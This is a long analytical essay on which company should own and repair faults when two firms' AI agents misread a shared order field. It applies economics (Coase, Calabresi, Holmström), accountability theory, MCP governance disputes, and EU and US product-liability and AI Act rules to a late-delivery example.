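The buyer or the marketplace could pay the seller. The seller would want at least €5,000, and the other two would benefit from paying up to €60,000 between them. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that people would always make such deals if dealing cost nothing, whoever the law made liable. In his main example, cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he forgoes that money if he keeps it. The steer costs him $3 either way, so his herd ends up the same size.

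The same reasoning applies to the chairs. If the seller bears the whole €90,000, it makes the repair. If the buyer bears it, the buyer pays the seller between €35,000 and €40,000 to make the repair. The upper limit is €40,000 because the marketplace would do the work for that price. The seller does the work in both cases, and liability only determines who pays for it.

In Medema's (2020) careful modern version of the theorem, rational parties will reach an efficient result however the law first distributes rights, provided bargaining is costless. Guaranteeing the same result under every distribution requires further assumptions, including that wealth doesn't limit how people express what something is worth to them. That assumption could fail for a small furniture shop that bore the whole loss, because it might not have €35,000 to offer the seller.

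Coase called the assumption that dealing is free "very unrealistic". The parties have to find each other, explain what they want, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. The buyer can't see inside the seller's agent, so it would have to keep checking deliveries to find out whether the repair had worked. If all this cost more than €55,000, the companies would do better to put up with the fault. Even if the deal cost little to make, it could stall because the buyer and the marketplace would each prefer the other to pay the seller's €5,000.

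Bargaining is less likely to work when many companies share the loss. If 300 buyers lose €100 each, none of them will negotiate over it. Coase discusses other arrangements for such cases. One firm can own all the activities and settle the matter by administrative decision, as a furniture group could if it owned both agents. A government can regulate, which he thought most promising for problems like smoke that affect large numbers of people. A marketplace that writes a definition into its rules is like a small-scale regulator, except that traders can leave. Sometimes doing nothing is best, because every arrangement has its own costs.

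### Putting the loss on the cheapest repairer

If deals are too expensive, it matters a lot who bears the loss initially. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 for putting the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent them at the lowest cost. In the example, this is the seller. If the marketplace's rules made the seller bear the whole €90,000 loss, the seller would spend €35,000 on the repair without any negotiation.

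The company that can repair a problem most cheaply may not be the one that appears to have caused it. The failure-attribution method that picks the earliest correctable action would pick the buyer, whose repair costs the most. In *Implications of Coase for Law*, Friedman gives the example of a steel mill that would stop polluting, at a cost of $80,000, if it faced a fee of $100,000 a year. Without the fee, the neighbouring landowners would solve the problem for $50,000 by planting trees instead of looking for tenants. Friedman adds that it is often far from obvious who can avoid a problem more cheaply.

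Whoever writes the rule therefore needs to know what a repair would cost each company, and the companies have reason to exaggerate. But putting the loss on the wrong company may not matter much. If the buyer bore the whole loss, it would repair the fault for €50,000. That is €15,000 more than the seller would spend, whereas leaving the loss in equal thirds wastes €55,000. A mistake matters more when the repair is barely worth making. If the fault cost only €45,000 a year, the buyer would not spend €50,000 to remove it, and the companies would miss the €10,000 gain from a repair by the seller.

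The cheapest repairer can also change with the number of companies affected. If a second seller interprets the field the same way, and each seller's repair costs €35,000, the two repairs cost €70,000. The marketplace operator might still be able to replace the field for everyone for €40,000. The operator is therefore the most likely candidate to repair faults in a shared form, but probably not to correct one agent's misreading of a clear form.

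Calabresi and Douglas Melamed suggested in 1972 that when nobody is sure who the cheapest avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily strike a deal with that party once it is identified. A marketplace operator already has an agreement with every trader, so it could bear the loss at first and then pay the seller to make the repair.

### Who should control the form

A company may also hold back because it doesn't trust the others to keep a deal. Suppose the buyer and the marketplace promise the seller a total of €20,000 if it makes its agent "handle deadlines properly". The work would cost the seller €35,000 and save it €30,000 in losses, so with the payment it expects to come out €15,000 ahead. After it has done the work, the others claim that the agent still doesn't handle deadlines properly and refuse to pay. A court would struggle to decide who was right. The seller is left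 €5,000 worse off than if it had done nothing, and a seller that expected this would never start. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart studied contracts for which listing every right in advance is too expensive. They distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which are all the others. Owning something means holding the residual rights over it. Transferring ownership therefore strengthens the new owner's reason to invest and weakens the previous owner's. Hart later developed the theory with John Moore, and it implies that control should go to the party whose investment matters most.

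If the seller's work matters most, the seller could run the software that converts arrival dates into dispatch dates, and switch it off if the others don't pay. If a well-designed form for all traders matters most, the marketplace should control the form. Sellers would then be more cautious about building anything that a change to the form could make useless. Choosing between these arrangements requires estimating how much harder each company would work if it had control, which is more difficult than estimating the cost of a repair.

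A party that controls an interface may still not repair it. The marketplace in the example already controls its form but doesn't fix it, because the repair would cost €40,000 and save the marketplace only €30,000.

### A repair that takes two companies

Now suppose the repair works only if the buyer and the seller each spend €20,000. The buyer's agent has to send an arrival date with the delivery address, and the seller's agent has to plan the dispatch using both. The total loss is still €90,000, shared equally among the three companies.

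| | Seller acts | Seller does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer acts** | Each gains €10,000 | Buyer loses €20,000 |
| **Buyer does nothing** | Seller loses €20,000 | No change |

Once both companies have decided to act, neither has reason to drop out, because it would save €20,000 but lose €30,000. A company also has no reason to start alone, because work on only one side would be wasted. Each will act only if it believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to act, because its expected saving exceeds €20,000 only above that probability. A believable promise could therefore be enough to get both to act, without any payment.

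If the seller has to bear the whole €90,000 loss, it would be willing to spend €20,000 on its half of the repair to avoid it. But that half is useless by itself, and the buyer has no reason to spend €20,000 on the other half because it no longer loses anything from late deliveries. Doing nothing is now the only stable outcome unless the seller pays the buyer. Any payment between €20,000 and €70,000 would leave both better off, but agreeing on one requires the negotiation that the liability rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Joint and several liability could have the same effect if the company that pays the claimant can't recover a share from the others.

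The repair can happen even if the loss is split unequally. Each company has reason to do its half if it would otherwise bear more than €20,000 of the loss and it trusts the other to act. If the seller's half cost €35,000 and the buyer's €5,000, splitting the loss into equal thirds would fail, because the seller would save only €30,000. A larger share of the loss would give the seller reason to act. When a repair is all or nothing, a suitable split always exists if the total loss exceeds the total cost of the work. But to find that split, someone needs to know both companies' costs and that the repair requires work from both.

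Many repairs can be partial. Each company might be able to reduce misreadings gradually by testing its agent more. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) is about groups whose members each choose how much effort to put into a joint result. Its best-known theorem is that no way of dividing the entire result among the members gives all of them reason to make the right amount of effort. As Rasmusen (1987) explains, a member who slacks keeps the full benefit of the effort saved, while all the members share the resulting loss.

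Suppose one more hour of a member's work would add *b* to the joint result and cost the member *c*. The group benefits from that hour whenever *b* is greater than *c*, but a member who receives a share *s* of the result benefits only when *s* × *b* is greater than *c*. The two conditions match for every member only if each has a share of 1, which is impossible for two or more members whose shares add up to 1. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, points out that this kind of argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and gives a longer proof for the rest.

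If the loss were split into equal thirds, the buyer and the seller would each stop testing when another euro spent on testing reduced the total loss by less than €3. If the seller bore the whole loss, it would test as much as it should, but the buyer would not test at all. To give both the right incentive, each would have to bear the full €90,000. They would then pay €180,000 between them, and someone outside the pair would have to keep the extra money. Baik describes a contract of this kind, in which each member receives an agreed sum if the joint result is good enough and nothing otherwise, and a principal keeps whatever the members forfeit.

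A marketplace could act as the principal by taking a deposit from both traders and keeping both deposits if late deliveries continued. It would then profit from faults in a form it controls, so paying the money into an independent fund would be safer. Holmström's theorem also depends on the members being indifferent to risk. Rasmusen shows that it no longer holds if they are risk-averse, as a small furniture company might well be.

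*Moral Hazard in Teams* also shows that comparing members is useful only for the information it provides. A marketplace can easily compare its sellers. If nearly every seller delivers late on orders that use the "deadline" field, the problem is probably in the form, whereas one late seller suggests a problem with that seller's agent.

All these calculations assume that a repair will work if the companies pay for it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work well on AI agents, which make decisions that people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. The incentives in the example apply to companies, which can respond to them, but a company can only pay for a repair that its engineers know how to make. If the two-sided repair had a 60% chance of working, each company would spend €20,000 to save an expected €18,000, so neither would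 repair its side even if it was certain that the other would.

### Control and responsibility in two papers from 2026

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use the theory of control to ask whether a platform or its user should decide if another company's AI agent may act in the user's account on the user's behalf. For example, the buyer's purchasing agent places orders through the buyer's marketplace account. In their model, the user, the agent's provider and the platform each invest first and then bargain over the gains.

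If the platform can refuse access, the user and the provider have nothing to fall back on when bargaining fails, so they invest less. If the user has the right to delegate, they both invest more, but the provider still has too little reason to reduce risks to others. Under the model's payoff formula, the provider pays the full cost of removing a risk but gets a third of the benefit. The seller in the example has the same problem because it bears a third of the loss.

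Zhang and Xu propose that platforms be free to refuse uncertified agents, but not to refuse certified ones merely because they are automated. They note that platforms know their interfaces best but may use safety requirements to hold back rivals. This risk is also a reason for caution about letting a marketplace alone define the terms of trade, particularly if it sells its own purchasing agent.

Zhang and Xu acknowledge that their model yields no unique liability rule. They suggest a principle much like Calabresi's, that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would be responsible if the agent exceeded its authority or failed to keep the required logs, and the platform would be responsible if it unfairly excluded certified agents or neglected the security of its interface. The late delivery fits none of these cases.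 The buyer's agent stayed within its authority, the marketplace excluded nobody, and an undefined date is not obviously a security problem. Zhang and Xu were concerned with access to accounts, so their model leaves out the seller's agent.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) uses promise theory, an approach first developed for software that configures computers. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. Burgess derives the Downstream Principle from this rule, making the receiver of a service responsible for what it accepts and for finding alternatives if a supplier fails. For example, an AI agent that acts on a bad answer from its language model is responsible for having accepted that answer.

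In the chair order, the seller's agent received the date and accepted it, so the seller is responsible for how its agent interpreted the date. But the buyer's agent then received the seller's acceptance, so the buyer is responsible for relying on it. Each company is downstream of the other, so the principle doesn't determine which one is responsible overall. Burgess accepts that in a system of many agents, a chain of responsibility may have "no unique and logical end", and expects that people will usually have to compromise.

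The Downstream Principle describes what happens in cloud software, where the system that made the request, and therefore received the reply, got nearly all of the code fixes. That doesn't prove that the receiver should make the repair, and in the example a repair by the buyer costs the most. The basic rule about promises is more useful for a repair that needs work from both sides. The seller can't promise that the buyer will do its half, so the seller couldn't fulfil a duty placed on it alone.

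### Many hands

Political theorists had met this difficulty in government long before there were AI agents. Dennis Thompson wrote in 1980 about the "problem of many hands" in judging the moral responsibility of public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), who include Nissenbaum, define it as the problem of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people caused. They recall three other barriers to accountability that she identified:

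- developers who treat bugs as unavoidable
- people who blame the computer
- companies that own software without being liable for it

The economic arguments are hard to defend when several companies contributed to a fault, because they base the duty to repair on a company's costs and not on its conduct. The seller could reasonably ask why it should spend €35,000 on a fault to which the buyer and the marketplace also contributed. Assigning repairs to whichever company can make them most cheaply also penalises good engineering to some extent, because a seller that makes its agent easy to change will have to make repairs more often.

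The best reply is that a repair duty applies regardless of who was at fault. *The Problem of Many Hands* distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking accountability. The marketplace could require the seller to change its agent by Friday without finding the seller at fault.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, take a similar approach to AI systems themselves. They would divide the rights and responsibilities of a legal person into separate parts and assign whichever parts solve a practical problem, without first settling whether an AI system is conscious or rational. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is hard to reach. This shows the law can assign an obligation for practical reasons, but the sale compensates the claimant without repairing whatever led to the claim.

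Even if the repair is assigned without blame, somebody must pay the €35,000 bill. The company that does the work need not pay all of it. If the three companies shared the cost equally, each would pay about €11,700 to save €30,000, and the seller would come out about €18,300 ahead without admitting any fault. The companies could agree on such a split beforehand in a cost-sharing clause.

If nobody looked into blame, though, a buyer would have less reason to check what a field means before trading on it, because the seller would fix any problem and the others would help pay. The marketplace could therefore order the repair immediately and consider carelessness later, when the buyer claims for its lost sales.

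## Proposals for a named interface owner in agent systems

A repair order that assigns no blame works only if it reaches a company that can do the work and has accepted the job. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent, including its actions and its guardrails. One company would then answer for the buyer's agent and another for the seller's, but neither would be responsible for what "deadline" means on the order form, which would be the interface owner's job.

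### Six candidates

An agent can't hold a duty, so when one agent delegates a task to another, the candidates for interface owner at either end are the companies that deploy them. In the table, "proposal" means that a published work assigns the role this way. "Inference" means that the idea extends a published work's findings to agents with different owners, which the work itself did not propose.

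| Candidate | What it can see | What it can change | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company whose agent delegates (the buyer) | Its own agent's records and the results it gets back | Its own agent and any connector it adds | Inference from Tang and colleagues, who found that the requesting system gets nearly all the code fixes |
| Company whose agent receives the task (the seller) | Its own agent's records and the orders from all its customers | Its own agent, including what it queries before accepting | Proposal by Burgess, who makes receivers responsible for what they accept |
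| Integrator | Both agents' configuration, if both companies allow it | The connection between the agents | Inference from Ma and colleagues, whose repair tool could edit both sides of a handoff |
| Framework operator | Messages on its platform and complaints from traders | The form, the rules and who may trade | Proposal by Reid and colleagues for the controls; inference that the operator should own the interface |
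| Protocol steward | The standard and the faults that users report | The standard and its official software | Proposal in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* to repair some faults in the protocol; inference that the steward should own them |
| Joint committee | Whatever its members share | Whatever its members agree to change | Inference from the railway bodies that look after the wheel and the rail |

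The buyer has a strong reason to act because it is the one waiting for the chairs. It can also repair some faults that show up only in a deal with another company. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. The company can prevent a repeat by having its agent ask for confirmation before committing, but it needs the marketplace's dispute process to contest the existing deal.

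The buyer is a poor owner for interfaces that its own agent doesn't use directly. If the seller's agent passes the delivery to a carrier's agent, the buyer may not know which carrier is involved. A repair by the buyer also wouldn't help the marketplace's other buyers.

The seller's agent has no reason to ask whether 14 May means dispatch or arrival when the date is valid and the field is familiar. Having it query every field on every order would remove much of the benefit of using agents. Burgess's principle doesn't settle the matter either, since each company is also a receiver.

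An integrator that could read both agents' instructions would probably find the mismatch quickly, but there may be no integrator. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that few coordinated several agents by design, even internally. Many companies buy agents from specialist suppliers, whose engineers often adapt them to the customer's systems. These engineers might own the connection between the buyer's agent and the buyer's stock records, but nobody hired an engineer to make the buyer's agent work with the seller's.

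The marketplace operator remains the strongest candidate to be responsible for fixing a fault in a shared form, though not for one agent's misreading of a clear field. But it may have a conflict of interest if it introduces its own agents. Reid and colleagues treat such a platform as one more participant, and the other traders could fairly object if that participant also decided what the order form meant.

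A protocol steward can reach far more systems than any marketplace, but it never sees the orders. A joint committee could combine records that the buyer and the seller hold separately, but it also needs a way to make decisions, which Britain's first wheel-rail body lacked.

### Which controls would have caught the late delivery

Reid and colleagues describe controls for a shared environment such as the marketplace. They offer these as options and don't claim that the list is complete. Some controls belong to the agreement that binds the companies, and others to the infrastructure where the agents operate. The last column shows how the controls might apply to the chairs, which is an inference.

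| Control | Where it belongs | Effect on the late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed vocabulary | Agreement | Prevents it, if the vocabulary defines "deadline" and both agents follow the definition |
| Message schemas that the platform enforces | Infrastructure | None, because 14 May is a valid date |
| Acknowledgement of the terms before commitment | Infrastructure | Reveals it before the chairs leave, if each agent has to spell out the dates |
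| Joint testing | Both | Reveals it before trading starts, if the test continues as far as the delivery |
| Authoritative way to settle disputes | Agreement | Settles the buyer's claim without changing the form |
| Signed log segments with a shared identity system | Infrastructure | Helps to explain it afterwards, if the logs record how each agent read the field |

The agreed vocabulary deals with the cause most directly. Reid and colleagues suggest defining terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". A marketplace could define all three and still leave "deadline" undefined, so somebody has to keep identifying words that need a definition as traders start to buy and sell other things. A schema with separate fields for dispatch and arrival could also prevent the fault, but its designer would first have to know that traders confuse the two.

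The acknowledgement is a last check in which both agents, before committing their companies, produce a structured statement of the terms that people can review and software can compare. If both agents wrote "deadline: 14 May", the statements would match and the chairs would still arrive late. If the marketplace required each agent to give a dispatch date and an arrival date, the buyer's agent would list arrival as 14 May and the seller's as 18 May. Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period before a deal becomes final, which would give the companies time to act on the difference.

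The agreement would require traders to take part in joint testing, and the marketplace would provide a test environment and share the results among them. A company that has no such environment, or doesn't know whom it will trade with, can build simulated trading partners. Reid and colleagues mention that these could be further copies of the company's own agent, but warn that such a test is less valid than a joint one. It would be useless in the chairs example, because two copies of the buyer's agent would both read "deadline" as the arrival date and the test would pass.

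An authoritative way to resolve disputes would settle whose agent was right. Reid and colleagues suggest specifying in advance the arbitrators, standard of evidence and cancellation period for disputed high-value deals. But an arbitrator's ruling on what "deadline" means repairs the interface only if someone is required to copy it into the vocabulary and tell the other traders. The controls that Reid and colleagues list for this kind of miscommunication don't include that step, though a marketplace could add it in one sentence.

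Joinable logs need more infrastructure. Each company records what its own agents do and signs the record with a cryptographic mark that only the holder of a key can produce but anyone can check. A shared identity system links each agent to the company that is accountable for it. An investigator can then combine the two companies' logs and detect whether anyone has altered them. Reid and colleagues point out that a signature shows only that the company committed itself to the record, not that the recorded action took place. Even so, if the seller's agent had to sign "dispatch by 14 May" when it accepted the order, the seller could hardly claim later that its agent had understood something else.

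A marketplace can't rely on the underlying protocol to supply these logs. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), explains that MCP's specification gives basic advice on logging and leaves the rest to developers, many of whom log little or nothing. Developers also decide whether to tie a session to an identity. Even where companies issue identities to their agents, different vendors' systems may not work together, and Reid and colleagues find that no institution clearly has the job of connecting them.

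### Open environments have nobody to convene the parties

A marketplace can make these controls a condition of trading, but Reid and colleagues find an "absence of convening authority" in open environments. No central party has the authority to make every company issue identities to its agents, to shut agents down across many deployments, or to set other rules for all companies. Shared standards bind only the companies that choose to adopt them.

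Agent identity is one example of why the gap is hard to close. A commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own machines have no comparable issuer. There may also be too many agents, in too many jurisdictions, for one body to cover. Reid and colleagues consider the technical standards mature but find no widely trusted issuer like Let's Encrypt, the free, automated service that provides certificates for secure websites. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might be best placed to organise one, and report that none has taken on the task.

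Withdrawing a credential is also difficult, because nobody can reliably notify everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems avoid this problem by making credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents. If a fault spread across several platforms, their operators would have no forum for agreeing on a halt. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt disrupted other people's business.

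Some purchases on the open internet may come with shared rules anyway. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise that an agent made the purchase. A card network can set conditions for the merchants that use it, so it could perhaps help the buyer find out who sold the chairs and where to send a complaint. But the network has no obvious reason to define delivery dates, and verifying the seller's identity would not oblige the seller to change its agent.

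### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a good test of stewardship because the project has written rules about who decides. These rules make a small group of core and lead maintainers responsible for every aspect of the project. The core maintainers meet every two weeks and can overrule other maintainers by majority vote. The lead maintainers can veto any decision, so a disagreement need not go on indefinitely.

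The core maintainers are responsible for any component without a dedicated maintainer. A marketplace could copy this rule by making its operator responsible for any field with no other owner. But the rules cover only the project's own work, such as its specification, software libraries and documentation. They don't assign anyone to repair a connection that two companies have built with the protocol.

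In April 2026 the security company OX Security criticized one way applications connect to MCP servers, which is to start the server as a program on the same machine. According to *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, attackers could take control of a machine if an application let untrusted input affect how it started a server. The researchers blamed the design of MCP's official libraries, which developers inherit when they build on them. They repeatedly asked Anthropic, which created MCP, to fix the design at the source, and argued that one change would protect every downstream project.

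According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the Model Context Protocol's architecture and called the behaviour "expected". OX Security's researchers said Anthropic considered the default secure and held developers responsible for checking the input to their applications. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* also reported the refusal.

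Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* divides responsibility in a similar way. The libraries don't protect an application and a local server from each other, and a company that runs such servers with restricted privileges has to enforce the restrictions itself. That part of the policy covers malicious programs, so it doesn't directly answer OX Security's complaint, which was about unchecked input. In both cases, though, the project expects whoever builds or deploys the application to provide the protection.

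The repairs that followed were in downstream projects. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes the researchers as saying that they went through more than 30 disclosure processes and helped to patch numerous projects. OX Security's list of affected products had ten entries in late April. Three (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT) had a patch, one had a warning, and six were marked only as "reported". The status of some of those six may have changed since, and some of their developers may not have agreed that anything needed fixing.

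Smimite, a downstream developer, wrote in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the complaint was worth reading but narrower than its headline suggested. It prompted them to audit their own MCP server. OX Security had a commercial interest, since it added protection against the problem to its own products after the research. Its estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers therefore deserves some caution, but the three patches show that some developers found something to change.

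Both sides could be right about the facts, because a library can behave as its maintainers intend while many developers use it unsafely. Similarly, Spark and Hive can each work as specified and still handle the same number differently. OX Security's argument resembles the economic case for assigning repairs to whoever can make them at the lowest cost, because one change upstream would replace dozens downstream. Whether the upstream change would cost less depends on how many existing applications would stop working if the libraries restricted what they could start.

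Outsiders were also unclear about who the steward was. Both the researchers and the press treated the refusal as Anthropic's, although Anthropic had donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*, the donation left the project's governance unchanged. Under the governance rules, maintainers serve as individuals, and no company has a reserved seat. The four participants in the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) in early April worked for AWS, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

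The Model Context Protocol project has a policy on where to report security problems. The maintainers of the affected library check whether other official libraries have the same flaw, so that they can release repairs together. If the flaw is in the specification, they take it up with the specification's maintainers. A separate interest group handles questions that don't fit one library. A report will therefore reach somebody with authority over the code. But if the maintainers regard the behaviour as intentional, a critic who wants the specification changed has to submit a formal proposal, and the core maintainers vote on it.

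Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that the foundation's governing board allocates money, while the project keeps control of its technical direction. The maintainers could therefore agree to an expensive repair but still depend on the board, or on their own employers, to pay for it.

The NSA objects more broadly to leaving such problems to one owner. It warns against treating MCP's weaknesses as isolated problems that somebody can patch at the interface, and calls for changes throughout, from protocol design to long-term monitoring. This is convincing for a weakness that involves libraries, applications and the machines they run on, because several parties have work to do. The undefined "deadline" is a much smaller problem that one owner with access to the order form could fix.

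### What an owner needs to make a repair

Suppose the marketplace operator agrees to own the order form, and an investigation finds that traders read "deadline" in two ways. To fix this, the operator needs at least access to records, authority over the connection, money and a test. This list is an inference from cases where repairs stalled.

The records have to show what each agent received, how it interpreted the field and when the chairs arrived. The operator already has the order, but it needs a right to the interpretation and delivery records, preferably one that traders agree to when they join.

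The operator needs the authority to change the form without asking every trader for consent. It also needs to be able to suspend the affected part of the connection while it makes the change, for example by requiring a person to confirm each delivery date. A suspension has to reach agents that are already negotiating, or they may continue under the old rules, like the agent that never learned of its lower spending limit.

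In the invented chair example, the operator would lose €10,000 a year by repairing the form, so the traders who benefit would have to contribute at least that much. The funding also has to last. The NSA notes that, according to the MCP project itself, many popular servers no longer have active maintainers. An order form could also lose its maintainers if the operator paid for a new definition once and then moved its staff to other work.

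An owner with records, authority and money may still decide that nothing is wrong, as Anthropic did over MCP. A deadline for that decision, as in the response plan, would help even then, because after a refusal traders at least know they have to build their own connectors.

The operator should place test orders with different sellers and follow each order until the goods arrive. The test has to include sellers that always took "deadline" to mean arrival, in case the repair makes their deliveries early. Because an agent may misread only some orders, the operator needs dozens of test orders for each seller. It could run most of these in a test environment, without moving any furniture, as long as each seller's agent has to produce an actual delivery schedule.

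Passing the test once is not enough, because the agents will change. NSA warns that an MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data after users have approved it, without asking them again. Sellers' agents could also change without notice, so the operator should require traders to report model updates and should repeat the test after each one. It should also run the test at regular intervals to catch updates that the sellers don't know about.

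## Integrator and component liability in law

A marketplace operator that agrees to own the order form also takes on the duty to repair it. If no company has agreed to repair the form, the general law applies. That law mostly determines who pays after someone is harmed, and only a small part of it can require a company to change its agent or its form.

The buyer of the late chairs lost only sales, which product liability law in Europe and the United States rarely compensates. Suppose instead that a care home orders a special chair that prevents pressure wounds in people who cannot move by themselves. A new resident needs the chair by 14 May. It arrives on 18 May, and by then she has a deep wound that will cost €300,000 in treatment and care. The home got its agent from a software vendor, whose standard instructions define a deadline as the day of arrival. The seller developed its own agent,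 which treats a deadline as the day of dispatch. As before, the marketplace operator did not define the deadline field.

### Defective products that meet their specifications

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers were careful. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and rules from 1985 still apply to older ones. Software is a product under the directive, and a company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so it can't avoid liability by arguing that it never sold its agent.

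Member states have to write the directive into national law by the same date, and the resident would sue under the law of her own country. If that country is late, she can't rely on the directive against a private company, because a directive creates no obligations between private parties until it is written into national law. She would have to use the older national law, under which software is less certain to count as a product.

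A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so it can be defective even if it meets the manufacturer's own specification. Courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it, including products that connect to it. The seller knew that its agent would take orders from many companies' agents and could have foreseen that some of those agents would mean arrival. A court could therefore find the seller's agent defective even though it did exactly what the seller specified, and could find the vendor's agent defective for much the same reason.

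The resident would still have a difficult case. People are entitled to expect a car or a patient hoist to be safe, but it is less clear what safety they may expect from software that orders furniture. The manufacturers would also argue that the wound was the fault of staff who did nothing when the chair failed to arrive. Under the directive, someone else's contributing mistake does not reduce a manufacturer's liability, but the resident still has to show that the defect caused the wound.

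If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the instructions that define "deadline" for each agent. A trader cannot demand this disclosure from another merely because a delivery was late. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

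The directive also covers components, meaning anything integrated into a product or connected to it, including software and some digital services. If a defective component makes a product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable alongside the product's manufacturer, provided the latter made or agreed to the connection. The seller agreed to connect its agent to the marketplace's order form, and the agent can't take orders there without it. The operator could therefore be liable as the maker of a defective component. The definition could even be stretched to make the two agents components of each other, though its drafters had in mind things like the traffic data that a navigation system receives.

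If an integrator had combined both agents and sold the result as one ordering system, the resident would have a much simpler claim. The integrator would be the manufacturer of the whole system and would be responsible for how its parts fit together. A component maker can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer, but the integrator can't use that defense for its own design.

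An integrator that compensates the resident can seek a contribution under national law from other liable companies. It cannot seek one from a small software supplier if it agreed to waive that right. The directive does not cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the integrator has nobody to pursue under it for faults in that software. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects.

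Only natural persons can claim under the directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not property used only for professional purposes or data used professionally. It does not compensate a company for lost sales, so the original buyer of the chairs would have no claim, and the care home could not recover the cost of extra staff. Most failures between two companies' agents will probably cause losses of this kind, so the companies would have to rely on their contracts.

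### When an integrator becomes a provider

The EU AI Act places most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

- puts its name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that stays high-risk
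- changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk

Ordering a chair is not a high-risk use, even for a care home. But if an integrator sets up a general office agent to decide, for a public authority, which residents qualify for a publicly funded chair, the integrator becomes the provider because the Act lists that use as high-risk. The agent's original supplier must then give the integrator information and technical access, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out turning its agent into a high-risk system.

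Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies the AI systems, tools, services or components used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to meet its duties. Suppliers of free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models are exempt. The agreement would give an integrator some of what an interface owner needs, such as the right to learn the meaning of a field that a supplier's agent uses, but it does not have to settle who pays for harm or who makes a repair.

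This rule is hard to apply to agents that find their suppliers while running. If a high-risk system calls another company's agent, that agent might count as a service used in the system, and the system's provider would need a written agreement with a company it has never dealt with. A cautious provider would limit its system to suppliers that have already signed an agreement.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. An integrator of high-risk agents therefore has at least another year before it must have such agreements.

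### Component parts in American law

American states make their own product liability law, but many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under Section 5, a company that sells a defective component is liable if the defect causes harm. The seller of a sound component can be liable only if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

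The rule for sound components comes close to an interaction-level diagnosis because it deals with parts that work separately but fail together. According to the Restatement's commentary, a company that designs a component specially for the combined product may be participating substantially. Neither building to the customer's specification nor giving technical advice is enough on its own. In the care home's case, a vendor that sold a standard agent would be fairly safe from liability, but one whose engineers worked with the marketplace on how the agent should fill in each field would be at more risk. Vendors therefore have some reason to avoid the joint work that might have revealed the two meanings of "deadline".

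Marketplace operators have a similar reason to limit their oversight of agents. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, expect a platform's liability to depend on how much control it exercises, for example by monitoring the agents on it. Watching orders closely would therefore help an operator find faults, but would also make it easier to sue.

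Whether the component parts doctrine applies depends on whether an agent is a product or a service, which American courts decide case by case. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) observes that courts are starting to treat AI systems as products, and cites a 2025 ruling that let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead. If an agent is a service, the resident would usually have to prove carelessness. Gabison and Xian write that a company using agents could be careless in selecting its agent or in supervising it, and they think supervision is the more likely ground once the agent starts choosing other agents by itself. They add that if a system is very complex or opaque, a court may infer carelessness from the harm alone, which is close to holding the defendant liable without fault.

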